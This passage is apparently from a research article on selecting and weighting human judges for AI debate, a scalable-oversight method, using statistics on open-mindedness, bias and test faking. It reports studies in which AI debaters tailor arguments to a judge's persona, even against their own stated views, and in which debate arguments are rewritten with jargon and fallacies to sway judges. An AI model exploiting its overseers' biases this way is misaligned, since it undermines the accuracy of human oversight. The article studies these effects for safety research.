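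If the conversations work by giving people good evidence, people who think beliefs should follow evidence ought to change their minds more. Costello and colleagues tested this with data from an experiment they had published in 2024. Of the 623 conspiracy believers in the analysis, 365 had discussed their theory with the AI and 258 had talked with it about something else. Discussing the theory reduced belief by a further 3.7 points for each additional standard deviation of AOT. The effect was about 12 points among people one standard deviation below the average on AOT, which implies about 16 points at the average and 20 points one standard deviation above it.

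The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.5 to 7 points, though it is statistically significant (p = 0.009). But Costello and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how likely the data are if AOT makes a difference with how likely they are if it makes none. It was 1.09, so someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should move only from 50% to 52% in favour of a difference.

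These two results can differ because the usual test measures only how surprising the data would be if AOT made no difference, while the Bayes factor also depends on how well the data fit the alternative, which covers a range of possible effects. If many of those effects are much larger than the observed one, the data support the alternative less strongly. The reanalysis is therefore only suggestive, and it was also one of many comparisons that the researchers had not planned.

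A second problem is that people filled in the AOT questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, so those who had changed their minds may have described themselves as more open-minded as a result. Costello and colleagues think this is less likely because average AOT scores were almost the same in both groups. But the averages would also match if people who had changed their minds rated themselves higher and people who had held firm rated themselves lower. Measuring AOT before the conversation would have ruled out this explanation.

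People scored higher on the questionnaire by disagreeing with each of its six items. The most representative item states that what a person believes to be true matters more than evidence against it. A tendency to agree with any statement could therefore explain part of the relation, as in some earlier studies.

In one version of the experiment, Costello and colleagues told 131 participants that their conversation was a debate with the AI. Belief fell by 11.9 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version, so there was no sign that an adversarial setting made people defensive. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so the debate framing could still have modestly weakened the effect. Unlike these participants, a judge who watches two AI systems argue doesn't have to defend a position in public, which may make it easier for the judge to change their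 mind.

In a separate experiment, people read a single message from the AI about their theory instead of conversing with it, which is more like judging from a transcript. Their belief fell by 11.8 points. After the researchers adjusted for the control group and starting beliefs, the effect was about 79% as large as that of a full conversation. People can apparently change their minds by reading alone, at least when the message addresses their own reasons.

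The effect was clearly smaller only when the researchers instructed the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments. Belief then fell by 3.8 points. This is good reason to think people were responding to what looked like evidence, and not just to a friendly or fluent machine.

### Moved by the truth or moved by anyone

In nearly all of these conversations, the AI argued for what the researchers took to be the truth. The result for AOT could therefore mean that people lowered their belief because they follow good evidence, or because they give way to any articulate opponent. The difference is crucial for a debate judge, because one of the two debaters is always arguing for the wrong answer.

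A judge's accuracy after a debate depends on two rates of switching:

final accuracy = share right at first × (1 − share of these who switch) + share wrong at first × share of these who switch

The table applies this to three invented groups of judges, 60% of whom are right before the debate.

| Judges | Switch when wrong | Switch when right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 20% | 10% | 62% |
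| Easily persuaded | 40% | 20% | 64% |
| Sensitive to evidence | 40% | 10% | 70% |

Easily persuaded judges switch answers twice as often as stubborn ones, both when they are wrong and when they are right, and gain only two more points. Judges who are sensitive to evidence gain much more because they readily give up mistaken answers but keep correct ones. An experiment in which the AI always argues against a false belief measures only the "switch when wrong" column, where easily persuaded and evidence-sensitive judges look identical.

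Being easily persuaded magnifies a debate's effect on accuracy, which helps slightly here because these debates favour the truth. It would hurt if the debater with the wrong answer were more skilful. If stubborn judges then switched 10% of the time when wrong and 20% when right, their accuracy would fall from 60% to 52%. The accuracy of easily persuaded judges, again switching twice as often, would fall to 44%.

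It is uncertain which kind of openness AOT scales measure. In Haran and colleagues' football study, high scorers did slightly worse when the facts were misleading, as easily persuaded people would. But high scorers are also less likely to believe superstitions and exaggerated political claims, which would be surprising if they believed whatever they heard.

Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 people and found that the conversations reduced belief by about 2 points more for each step on a seven-step scale of trust in AI, though people with little trust still changed their minds substantially. This raises a similar concern, because trusting a speaker doesn't protect people when the speaker is wrong. A judge who trusts AI in general also has no reason to trust one debater over the other.

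Liu and colleagues tested whether debaters can win by style. They wrote AI debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgment, for example by adding jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. On average, rewriting moved judgments 8.6 percentage points toward that side. The 88 judges who afterwards correctly identified which side had used such tactics chose it less often than the other judges did (48% compared with 63%). This suggests that fair judgment partly depends on spotting tricks, a skill that questionnaires about open-mindedness don't test. But judges may also have rejected a side first and then looked harder for tricks in its arguments.

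A direct test would measure people's actively open-minded thinking, then randomly assign them to hear an AI system argue for a true or a false answer. If high scorers moved further than low scorers toward true answers but not toward false ones, the trait would be useful in a judge. If they moved further toward both, the scale would mainly be measuring persuadability. Consultancy already provides this design, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer part of the time.

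### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Researchers can also instruct AI judges to adopt particular beliefs or attitudes. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of individual human participants and asked it to judge as each person would. After debates, these AI judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the assigned persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Without a persona, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as the human judges.

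The rise in accuracy is hard to explain, because many of the personas included mistaken beliefs about the virus. The personas also didn't make the model closely match the people it was imitating. In debates, it gave the same answer as the human judge 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges with these levels of accuracy would agree about 60% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. We might therefore learn little about how open-minded people judge by giving an AI judge an open-minded persona.

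Carro and colleagues told several older language models to hold either a correct or a mistaken general belief about a subject, and found that these assigned beliefs could seriously hinder the models. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 was right before and after each procedure.

| Assigned belief | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.4%, rising to 93.4% | 92%, falling to 75% |
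| Mistaken | 13.1%, falling to 8.1% | 11%, rising to 21% |

In consultancy, the model gave up correct and mistaken answers alike, much like the easily persuaded judges in the earlier example, and its overall accuracy fell slightly. In debate, it moved a little further toward whichever belief it had been assigned. Other models behaved differently when assigned a mistaken belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debates, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

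The instructions may explain some of this. Carro and colleagues told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. These demands conflict, and the models may have balanced them differently. Similarly, telling a model to be open-minded might make it change its answer more often without making it better at judging when it should, so researchers would need to count both justified and unjustified changes before using such a prompt.

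AI debaters may also adapt to what they know about a judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, let models read a description of the judge and then choose which side of a subjective question to defend. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge's persona, even when they had earlier said they preferred the opposite answer. The judge was a language model, so the study doesn't show whether people would find the resulting arguments more convincing.

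When researchers assign opposite sides, as Rahman and colleagues did, the debaters can't both argue for the answer the judge would like to hear, but each can still fit its arguments to the judge. If debaters knew that every judge had a high AOT score, for instance, both could adopt the cautious style that high scorers trusted in Baron and High's studies.

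## Choosing or weighting debate judges by trait: how large the gain would be

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, asked social scientists to find out which people judge debates well. They took their model from forecasting, where the Good Judgment Project had identified "superforecasters", amateurs who stayed more accurate than their peers for years. They hoped researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges" too. To do that, researchers would need to know whether they can tell good judges from bad ones, and whether someone who judges well on one subject also judges well on others.

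Irving and Askell suggested filtering judges by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, of experts, or of people who had more time to think. Ideally, a filter would not require anyone to know the right answers, since debate is meant for questions where nobody does. A trait questionnaire meets that condition, but researchers still need questions with known answers to check whether a filter works. Irving and Askell also warned that any filter could bias the choice of judges.

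Irving and Askell also suspected that debate amplifies whatever judges bring to it, though they described this as only an intuition. Debaters would help good judges become better but would learn to exploit the biases of poor ones. If so, a small improvement could matter a great deal for judges near the threshold between good and poor, and very little for judges far from it.

Most of the work since then has been more about the rules of debate than the choice of judges. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes research at OpenAI in late 2019 on how people could get correct answers from experts without being experts themselves. One result was a proposal to let debaters cross-examine each other. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since returned to the choice of judges in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, which includes the open question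 of whether to "downweigh less calibrated individuals" when combining people's judgments. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026), which Irving co-wrote, still describes the human judgments used in AI training as "strikingly under-examined".

The little evidence on individual judges does not support choosing them by background. Liu and colleagues found that people who reported more experience of debating or judging were no more accurate, nor were people who felt more confident. Nobody seems to have published a correlation between accuracy in judging AI debates and actively open-minded thinking, intellectual humility or science curiosity. For now, the likely gain has to be estimated from a formula and from research on other tasks.

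### The gain from selecting judges

Psychologists who study hiring face the same problem when they choose applicants by a test score. If the relation between score and performance is a straight line, the expected gain is:

gain in accuracy = correlation between trait and accuracy × average standard score of those chosen × spread of accuracy

A standard score is the number of standard deviations a person is above or below average. The spread is the standard deviation of judges' true accuracy, the share of debates each would get right over a very long run. The formula includes the correlation because someone one standard deviation above average on the trait is expected to be only that fraction of a standard deviation above average in accuracy.

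Suppose that judges are right 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so that about two-thirds of them are right between 62% and 78% of the time. Suppose also that a trait correlates with accuracy at 0.20, and that researchers choose the fifth of candidates who score highest on it. If trait scores follow a bell curve, the chosen judges will average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean on the trait. The expected gain in accuracy is 0.20 × 1.40 × 8, or about 2.2 percentage points, so the chosen judges would be right about 72% of the time.

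The table shows how the gain in points changes with the correlation and with how selective the researchers are.

| Correlation between trait and accuracy | Choosing the top half | Choosing the top fifth | Choosing the top twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.20 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.30 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

A correlation of 0.20 is probably too high. AOT correlated with forecasting accuracy at only 0.10, and humility with disbelief in false claims at about 0.15. In the headline study, AOT had almost no relation to myside bias, which is the problem researchers would most want to solve by filtering judges.

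The spread of 8 points is a guess. If the spread in judges' true accuracy were only 4 points, every gain in the table would be half as large. Researchers could easily overestimate the spread, because judges' scores also differ through luck. Someone who is right 70% of the time in the long run will often get five or eight out of nine debates right. The formula is valid only if the correlation and the spread are both based on true accuracy or both based on observed scores.

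To fill 100 judging places with the top fifth of candidates, researchers have to test 500 people and turn 400 away. This is easy if the test is a short questionnaire and plenty of people are willing to judge, but not if judges need rare expertise.

Researchers can also select verdicts instead of people. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%. This gain is much larger than 2.2 points, but they discarded 72% of the verdicts to get it. Some of the gain may also have come from easier claims, which more people felt sure about. The method may not work for every kind of debate, since Liu and colleagues found no relation between confidence and accuracy.

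### Weighting votes on a panel

Researchers could let everyone vote and give better judges more weight, instead of turning people away. Bayes' rule gives the best weights if we treat each vote as evidence. A judge who is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to vote for an answer when it is right as when it is wrong, so the vote has a likelihood ratio of 4. For a judge who is right 60% of the time, the ratio is 60 to 40, or 1.5.

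Suppose one judge who is right 80% of the time disagrees with two who are each right 60% of the time. Together, the votes of the two weaker judges have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. That is less than 4, so the panel should follow the better judge. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives each judge a fixed weight:

weight = log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

The panel adds up the weights on each side and chooses the side with the larger total. Under simple majority voting, these three judges would be right 74.4% of the time, which is worse than the best judge alone. With log-odds weights, the best judge always decides, so the panel is right 80% of the time.

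Weighted voting can be more accurate than following the best judge. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, gives the example of two people who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, compared with 90% for either expert alone. Weighted voting is right 92.7% of the time, because the three weaker members break the tie when the experts disagree.

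Trait scores would rarely produce such large differences between judges. On a panel whose members are right 72%, 68% and 68% of the time, the best judge's vote has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, while the other two votes together have a ratio of about 4.5. The two weaker judges therefore still outvote the best one whenever they agree, so weighting never changes the verdict. With or without weights, the panel is right 77.6% of the time, which is better than any of its members because two judges can outvote a third who is wrong.

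These accuracies are close to those a trait could predict. With a correlation of 0.20 and a spread of 8 points, judges one standard deviation above average on the trait would be expected to be right 71.6% of the time, and those one standard deviation below 68.4% of the time. If an odd-sized panel contained only these two kinds of judge, it would need at least 13 members before the weights could overturn a majority. With 13 members, that would happen only if all six high scorers voted against all seven low scorers.

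Weighting votes by confidence has also made little difference so far. When Carro and colleagues combined their judges' verdicts after a debate, a simple majority was right 62.5% of the time and a confidence-weighted vote was right 65.3% of the time. The percentages imply 72 panels, so weighting added two correct verdicts. It had also added two before the debate, so both methods improved by the same amount.

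The formula gives a negative weight to people who are right less than half the time, so the panel would count each of their votes for the opposite answer. Romaniega Sancho avoids this by giving every voter a weight of at least one, and also allows for errors in measuring people's competence. Reversing votes would be especially risky in political debates, because a partisan might be wrong most of the time when the truth favours the other party but right most of the time when it favours their own. Researchers would therefore have to know the answers already to tell which votes to reverse.

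### Shared errors and balanced panels

The panel calculations assume that judges make mistakes independently. But shared political bias makes many judges wrong about the same claims, and a panel improves on its members only when some of them are right while others are wrong.

The table uses invented examples to show how much this matters. In them, the truth suits one party on half of all claims and the other party on the rest. Every judge is right 70% of the time overall, but unbiased judges are equally accurate on both kinds of claim, while biased judges do better when the truth suits their own party. Each panel has ten members and settles ties with a coin toss.

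| Accuracy when the truth suits the judge's party / the other party | One judge | Ten judges from one party | Five judges from each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 70% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% / 60% | 70% | 86% | 91% |
| 95% / 45% | 70% | 69% | 94% |

When bias is strong, a panel of ten judges from one party does slightly worse than one judge alone. The panel is almost always right when the truth suits its members, but when it doesn't, the majority usually outvotes the few who are correct. Adding more judges from the same party makes this worse. A panel with five judges from each party avoids the problem because their biases are opposed.

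For comparison, making each unbiased judge 2.2 points more accurate, as in the earlier illustration, would raise the panel's accuracy from 90% to about 93%. Balancing a panel gains more than that if judges are even moderately biased, and researchers only need to ask judges about their party or prior belief. But balancing doesn't help a judge who works alone, and it can't correct mistakes that both sides share. Researchers also need to balance the panel on the relevant belief, since equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could still agree about nuclear power.

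A biased judge's vote can still be useful if researchers take its direction into account. Someone with the 95% and 45% accuracies in the table votes for their own party's answer 95% of the time when it is right and 55% of the time when it is wrong, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7. The same judge votes for the other side's answer 45% of the time when it is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong, a likelihood ratio of 9. A panel should therefore give more weight to a partisan's vote for the other side, which it can't do if it assigns each judge a single weight.

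Research on AI judges shows how much shared errors can cost. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of a panel's errors, from which one can work out how many independent judges a panel is worth:

equivalent independent judges = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation between their errors)

In the table's example of strong bias, the errors of two judges from the same party correlate at about 0.30, so ten of them give less information than three independent judges. The AI judges in *SLMJury* shared most of their mistakes, and the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

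*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports similar results for panels of copies of one model. On one test, errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of Qwen3 and at 0.66 to 0.71 among copies of MiniMax. Predictions based on independent errors were typically wrong by 8 or 9 percentage points, while predictions that included the correlation were wrong by less than one. People's errors are probably less correlated than those of identical models, but nobody has measured the correlation among debate judges who share a political outlook.

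Discussion helped diverse panels of AI judges in a study by Carro and colleagues. In panels of seven that combined up to five models and a range of personas, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% after the judges discussed a debate they had read. Among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though the fall could be due to chance. The diverse panels varied in both model and persona, so it isn't clear which helped. In the same study, discussion didn't improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% afterwards.

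### Track records and direct tests

Forecasting tournaments offer the best evidence about how to find people with good judgment. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, reviewed more than 40 measures and sorted them into five groups, roughly in order of how well they predict skill:

1. past accuracy
2. agreement with other forecasters
3. behaviour, such as how often people update their forecasts
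4. traits and abilities, including AOT and intelligence
5. expertise, such as knowledge of the subject and professional experience

The Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters by past accuracy alone, taking the top 2% at the end of each season, after about nine months and more than 100 questions. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) reports that such elite forecasters do better in both polls and prediction markets, and recommends small, select crowds.

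Judges could build up a track record by judging practice debates on questions with known answers. The main difficulty is luck, which has a large effect on short records. The correlation between a judge's practice score and true accuracy is:

correlation = √(variance of true accuracy / (variance of true accuracy + variance due to luck))

With an average accuracy of 70% and a standard deviation of 8 points, the variance of true accuracy is 0.08² = 0.0064. The variance due to luck is about 0.204 divided by the number of practice debates. The table compares a questionnaire with practice records of different lengths, assuming 11 minutes per session, the average Rahman and colleagues report.

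| Method | Time per candidate | Correlation with true accuracy | Gain from choosing the top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait questionnaire | a few minutes | 0.20 (assumed) | 2.2 points |
| 9 practice debates | 1.7 hours | 0.47 | 5.3 points |
| 20 practice debates | 3.7 hours | 0.62 | 7.0 points |
| 50 practice debates | 9.2 hours | 0.78 | 8.8 points |

On these assumptions, two practice debates would predict accuracy slightly better than the questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.24. But the calculation assumes that people judge real debates as accurately as practice ones, which Irving and Askell listed as an open question. If true accuracy on the two kinds of debate correlated at only 0.50, the gains from using practice records would be half as large, and nine practice debates would predict accuracy only slightly better than the questionnaire.

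Practice questions on neutral subjects are the most likely to mislead, because a judge with an excellent record on detective stories might still be unfair about gun control. The practice questions should therefore come from the same contested subject as the real ones, and the true answers should favour each side equally often.

Many important questions have no known answers, or won't have them for years. For such questions, forecasting researchers sometimes score people on how closely they agree with the average forecast, which is the kind of filter Irving and Askell wanted. In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023) describe past accuracy as the best predictor of future accuracy, but found that agreement scores can identify talented forecasters before the outcome is known. This works when the crowd is usually right. But if most of a panel shares a political bias,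 agreement scores would penalise the judges who resist it, so researchers would first need to balance the panel.

A shorter test might be enough. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an article about research led by Himmelstein, an easily administered test predicted more than 60% of the variation in forecasting performance in other settings, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77. In the example above, a test of debate judging that worked as well would give a gain of nearly 9 points, about four times the gain from the trait. Nobody has built such a test, and forecasting skill may be easier to measure, since people can make many forecasts in the time it takes to read one debate.

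Researchers could also test directly for myside bias on the subject of the debate, whereas AOT and general humility scales cover habits of thought in general. In the headline study by Hubeny and colleagues, people who favoured their party on half of the headlines also tended to favour it on the other half. Headlines take seconds to judge, so a test with 80 of them would take less time than a few practice debates.

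A low bias score isn't enough to make someone a good judge, because a person who tossed a coin for every headline would show no bias. Researchers would have to combine the bias score with a measure of discernment, and check whether people who are fair about headlines are also fair about debates, where each side can answer the other.

Trait questionnaires might still be useful before judges have a track record. But in the forecasting tournament, intelligence and political knowledge each predicted accuracy about twice as strongly as AOT did. A questionnaire would be worth adding only if it improved predictions already based on tests of intelligence and political knowledge.

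### An experiment to measure the effect

To find out whether a trait identifies better judges, researchers would have to measure it before the debates, not afterwards as Costello and colleagues did. They should also measure party, prior belief about each claim, intelligence and knowledge of the subject, to tell what the trait adds beyond these.

Researchers would then assign judges at random to debate or consultancy, which Rahman and colleagues did not do. In consultancy, the AI system should argue for the right answer half the time, so they can tell judges who follow the evidence from those who are easy to persuade.

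Finally, researchers would score each judge separately on congenial truths, which suit the judge's side, and uncongenial ones, which don't. An overall score can hide important differences. Suppose low scorers on the trait correctly judge 80% of congenial truths and 60% of uncongenial ones. The table shows three ways high scorers might differ.

| High scorers are | Congenial truths | Uncongenial truths | Overall accuracy |
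|---|---|---|---|
| Fairer | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Better informed but no fairer | 85% | 65% | 75% |
| Less loyal but no more accurate | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Fairer judges and better-informed judges are equally accurate overall here, but only the fairer judges have a smaller gap between the two kinds of claim. Measuring only the gap would be the opposite mistake, because it would favour the less loyal judges, who are no more accurate overall than low scorers.

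The experiment would need many more judges than most debate studies have had. Researchers need about 194 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20 at the usual significance level. With the 68 judges that Rahman and colleagues recruited, the correlation would have to be at least about 0.33 for researchers to have the same chance of detecting it.

Even 194 is too few unless researchers know each judge's true accuracy. In practice they see a limited number of verdicts, and luck weakens the correlation they observe:

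observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy scores)

Reliability is the share of the variation in judges' scores that comes from true differences in accuracy. With nine verdicts per judge and the same assumptions as before, reliability is about 0.22 (0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.0226)). A true correlation of 0.20 would then appear as about 0.09 (0.20 × √0.22). The table shows how many judges researchers would need to detect it.

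| Verdicts per judge | Expected observed correlation | Judges needed | Time per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | about 6,400 | 11 minutes |
| 9 | 0.09 | about 890 | 1.7 hours |
| 20 | 0.12 | about 510 | 3.7 hours |
| 50 | 0.16 | about 320 | 9.2 hours |
| No limit | 0.20 | 194 | |

The judges in Rahman and colleagues' study completed an average of 8.8 debates or 6.6 consultancy sessions. With about nine verdicts from each of 68 judges, a trait's true correlation with accuracy would have to be about 0.71 for the study to detect it reliably. Carro and colleagues had 507 participants, but each gave a verdict on only one claim. Even if they had measured AOT and everyone had judged the same kind of debate, they would have missed a true correlation of 0.20 between AOT and accuracy almost nine times out of ten. A null result from a study of either size would therefore be weak evidence that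 traits don't matter.

Some of the most interesting comparisons need even larger samples. If a trait correlated with accuracy at 0.20 in debate and not at all in consultancy, researchers would need about 385 judges in each procedure to detect the difference, even with perfect measures of accuracy. The gap in accuracy between congenial and uncongenial truths is also noisier than overall accuracy, because each of the two accuracy rates is based on only half of the verdicts.

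*Can we trust the judge?*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests testing judges on each smaller claim within a debate. Researchers could then learn more from each debate about how well a judge tells true claims from false ones and how well the judge's confidence matches their accuracy. But a judge who misunderstands a debate may get several claims wrong for the same reason, so ten claims from one debate provide less information than ten separate debates. A judge could also get most of the smaller claims right and still choose the wrong winner.

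It would be cheaper for every team running a debate study to give its judges the same short questionnaires beforehand. No single study would need to be large enough on its own, because researchers could combine the results. They would have to analyse debate and consultancy separately and record which side each true answer favoured. Otherwise, the combined data would show only whether high scorers are more accurate in general.

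## Faking, skewed panels and exclusion when a score decides who judges

In most research on these traits, people gain nothing by scoring high. When recruiters use a questionnaire to choose paid debate judges, candidates have a reason to give the answers recruiters want. Those answers are easy to guess on these scales, because candidates only have to agree with statements about considering contrary evidence or questioning their own opinions.

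### How far applicants raise their scores

*Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) combined 20 studies in which the same people took a personality test twice, once as real applicants and once when little depended on the result. People described themselves more favourably as applicants. *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026), a review by the test developer ITB Academic Tests, puts the increases at about 0.44 standard deviations for extraversion and 0.59 for conscientiousness. An increase of 0.59 means the average applicant scores higher than about 72% of people who answer with little at stake.

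Applicants seem to exaggerate openness, a personality trait related to AOT, less than conscientiousness. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) compared applicants with non-applicants in 33 studies and found a difference of 0.13 for openness and 0.45 for conscientiousness. But the pattern changed for certain jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants exaggerate whatever traits the job seems to require. Candidates who saw an advertisement for fair-minded debate judges would know to exaggerate their open-mindedness, so the figure for conscientiousness is probably the better guide to how much their scores would rise.

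Exaggeration changes candidates' ranking when some exaggerate more than others. If all candidates raised their scores equally, the ranking would stay the same. Suppose half of the candidates answer honestly and the other half add one standard deviation to their scores. If researchers choose the top fifth, about 82% of those chosen will be people who exaggerated. Groups like the Good Judgment forecasters also score so high on AOT scales that even modest exaggeration would push many of them close to the maximum, where the scale can't rank them.

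Two recent reviews measured how much faking reduces validity, the correlation between test scores and an outcome such as job performance. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues) compared tests of existing employees with tests of applicants. *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues) combined 80 pairs of honest and motivated samples, 25 of which involved real applicants. The last column of the table applies the reviews' results to the gain of 2.2 percentage points in the earlier example, where researchers chose the top fifth on a trait that correlated with accuracy at 0.20.

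| Evidence | Share of validity that remains | Gain in judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Loy and colleagues, matched studies (0.27 falls to 0.12) | 44% | 1.0 points |
| Loy and colleagues, unmatched studies (0.17 falls to 0.13) | 76% | 1.7 points |
| Speer and colleagues | 64% to 72% | 1.4 to 1.6 points |

Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025), in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, likewise conclude that faking makes the tests less valid but that they still predict something useful. All this research is about ordinary personality tests, so faking could reduce validity more or less for tests of actively open-minded thinking or intellectual humility.

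### Tests that are harder to fake

The easiest remedy is to warn candidates against faking. In a meta-analysis that ITB Academic Tests cites, warnings reduced faking by 0.31 standard deviations. But warnings can make honest, self-critical candidates anxious, and those may be the people a humility test is meant to find. Recruiters can also reword items to make the better answer less obvious, although very neutral items may fail to identify people at the extremes.

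Forced-choice tests make candidates choose between statements that sound equally good, such as "I look for evidence against my views" and "I finish what I start". *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* combined studies of such tests and found that scores rose by only 0.06 standard deviations when the stakes were high. But the method works best when candidates can't tell which quality the recruiters value more, and someone applying to judge debates could easily guess.

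A disguised test such as the Science Curiosity Scale prevents faking for a while, but if it became an entry test, candidates would soon tell each other what it measured. Recruiters would also be misleading people about a test that affects their pay.

Overclaiming tests have a similar weakness, because they stop working once the list of invented items leaks. ITB Academic Tests considers their practical use limited. Candidates can now also ask an AI system to answer for them. *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, each comparing 100 working adults with 100 runs of ChatGPT. Without coaching, ChatGPT didn't consistently fake better than people. But coaching reduced its overclaiming, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

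Performance tests are harder to fake because candidates have to do the task instead of describing themselves. Stanovich and Toplak argue that researchers who want to know how someone treats evidence on a contested issue should give them evidence against one of their beliefs and see how they respond. Candidates can still cheat on a test that scores only bias. A conservative who realizes what the test is for could accept every headline that suits liberals. This strategy fails if the test also scores accuracy, because some of those headlines are false.

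A performance test still measures how people judge when they know they are being assessed. To find out how they judge at other times, researchers could mix debates with known answers into the ordinary work without telling the judges which ones they are. However, judges would then spend part of their paid time on questions that researchers have already settled.

### How selection tilts a panel

Selection can change a panel's politics even if every candidate answers honestly. Stanovich and Toplak put the correlation between AOT and political ideology at 0.20 to 0.30, with liberals scoring higher. The formula for the gain in accuracy has a simple counterpart here:

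shift in the panel's politics = correlation between trait and ideology × average standard score of those chosen

If the correlation is 0.25 and the panel is the top fifth of candidates, who average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean score, the panel's average moves 0.25 × 1.40 = 0.35 standard deviations to the left. About 64% of the judges will then come from the left half of the candidates. The table gives this share for other cases, assuming that both measures follow bell curves. The last row uses the correlation that Stanovich and Toplak found with their own 13-item scale.

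| Correlation between AOT and liberalism | Choosing the top half | Choosing the top fifth | Choosing the top twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 56% | 61% | 66% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 64% | 70% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 67% | 74% |
| 0.36 | 62% | 70% | 78% |

The correlation with religiosity is about as strong in the opposite direction, at −0.20 to −0.30 on scales that avoid the word "belief". With a correlation of −0.25, a panel of the top-scoring fifth of candidates would be 0.35 standard deviations less religious than the candidates as a whole, and only 36% of its members would come from the more religious half. An older scale correlated with self-reported religiosity at −0.58. A panel chosen with that scale would be 0.81 standard deviations less religious, and about 17% of its members would come from the more religious half.

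A tilt of this size can cancel the benefit of selection on some questions. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time when the truth suits their own side and 60% of the time when it suits the other. Judges chosen at random from an evenly divided pool would average 70%, whichever side the truth suited. Now suppose selection adds 2.2 points to everyone's accuracy but makes the panel 64% left and 36% right. The average judge will be right 75.0% of the time when the truth suits the left, but only 69.4% when it suits the right. The selected judges are more accurate overall, but slightly less accurate than random ones on the half of the questions where the truth suits the right.

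### When the gap is the test's fault

Some of the gap in AOT scores came from the items themselves, as when people lost points for consulting religious authorities. Rewriting such items could make the scale less useful. In Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman's analysis of the 41-item scale, the cluster of mostly belief-revision items was the main predictor of superstition and of trust in alternative medicine. Stanovich and Toplak found that other items predicted superstition equally well, and they reworded the belief items instead of dropping them all.

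A gap that remains after neutral rewording may be real. Stanovich and Toplak think the remaining correlation with religiosity probably reflects how comfortable people are with answers that feel intuitive or that they learned through repetition. But a real difference in thinking style can be irrelevant to judging debates. Conservatives score lower on AOT without showing more myside bias, so a recruiter who used the score to measure fairness would underrate them on average.

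For an entry test, the important comparison is between people from different groups who have the same score. If the correlation with ideology is 0.25, candidates in the left half score about 0.40 standard deviations higher on average than those in the right half. Suppose the two halves are equally accurate as judges, and AOT predicts accuracy within each half as in the earlier example. A candidate from the right half would then be about 0.6 percentage points more accurate than one from the left half with the same score (0.20 × 0.40 × 8), so the test would underrate the right half. If the left half were instead 0.6 points more accurate on average, candidates with the same score would be equally accurate, and the test would be fair to both halves.

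Researchers would struggle to tell these cases apart. Even with perfect measures of accuracy, they would need about 2,450 judges from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 points. Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19 suggest no large difference between judges with opposing beliefs, but the study was small. Recruiters will have to choose a selection rule without knowing whether the gap in scores is deserved.

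### Selecting within each group

Researchers could keep the panel evenly divided by taking the top fifth of the left half and the top fifth of the right half. The expected gain in accuracy would differ from that of a single cutoff by less than 0.1 percentage points, whether or not the gap in scores between the two groups reflects a real difference in accuracy.

Another option is to reject only the lowest scorers and choose among the rest by lottery. ITB Academic Tests suggests that personality tests may be better at identifying very low levels of a relevant trait than at finding the best applicants. The table compares the three rules, assuming a correlation of 0.25 with ideology and the same accuracy as before.

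| Selection rule | Gain in accuracy | Share of judges from the left half |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of all candidates | 2.2 points | 64% |
| Top fifth within each half | 2.2 points | 50% |
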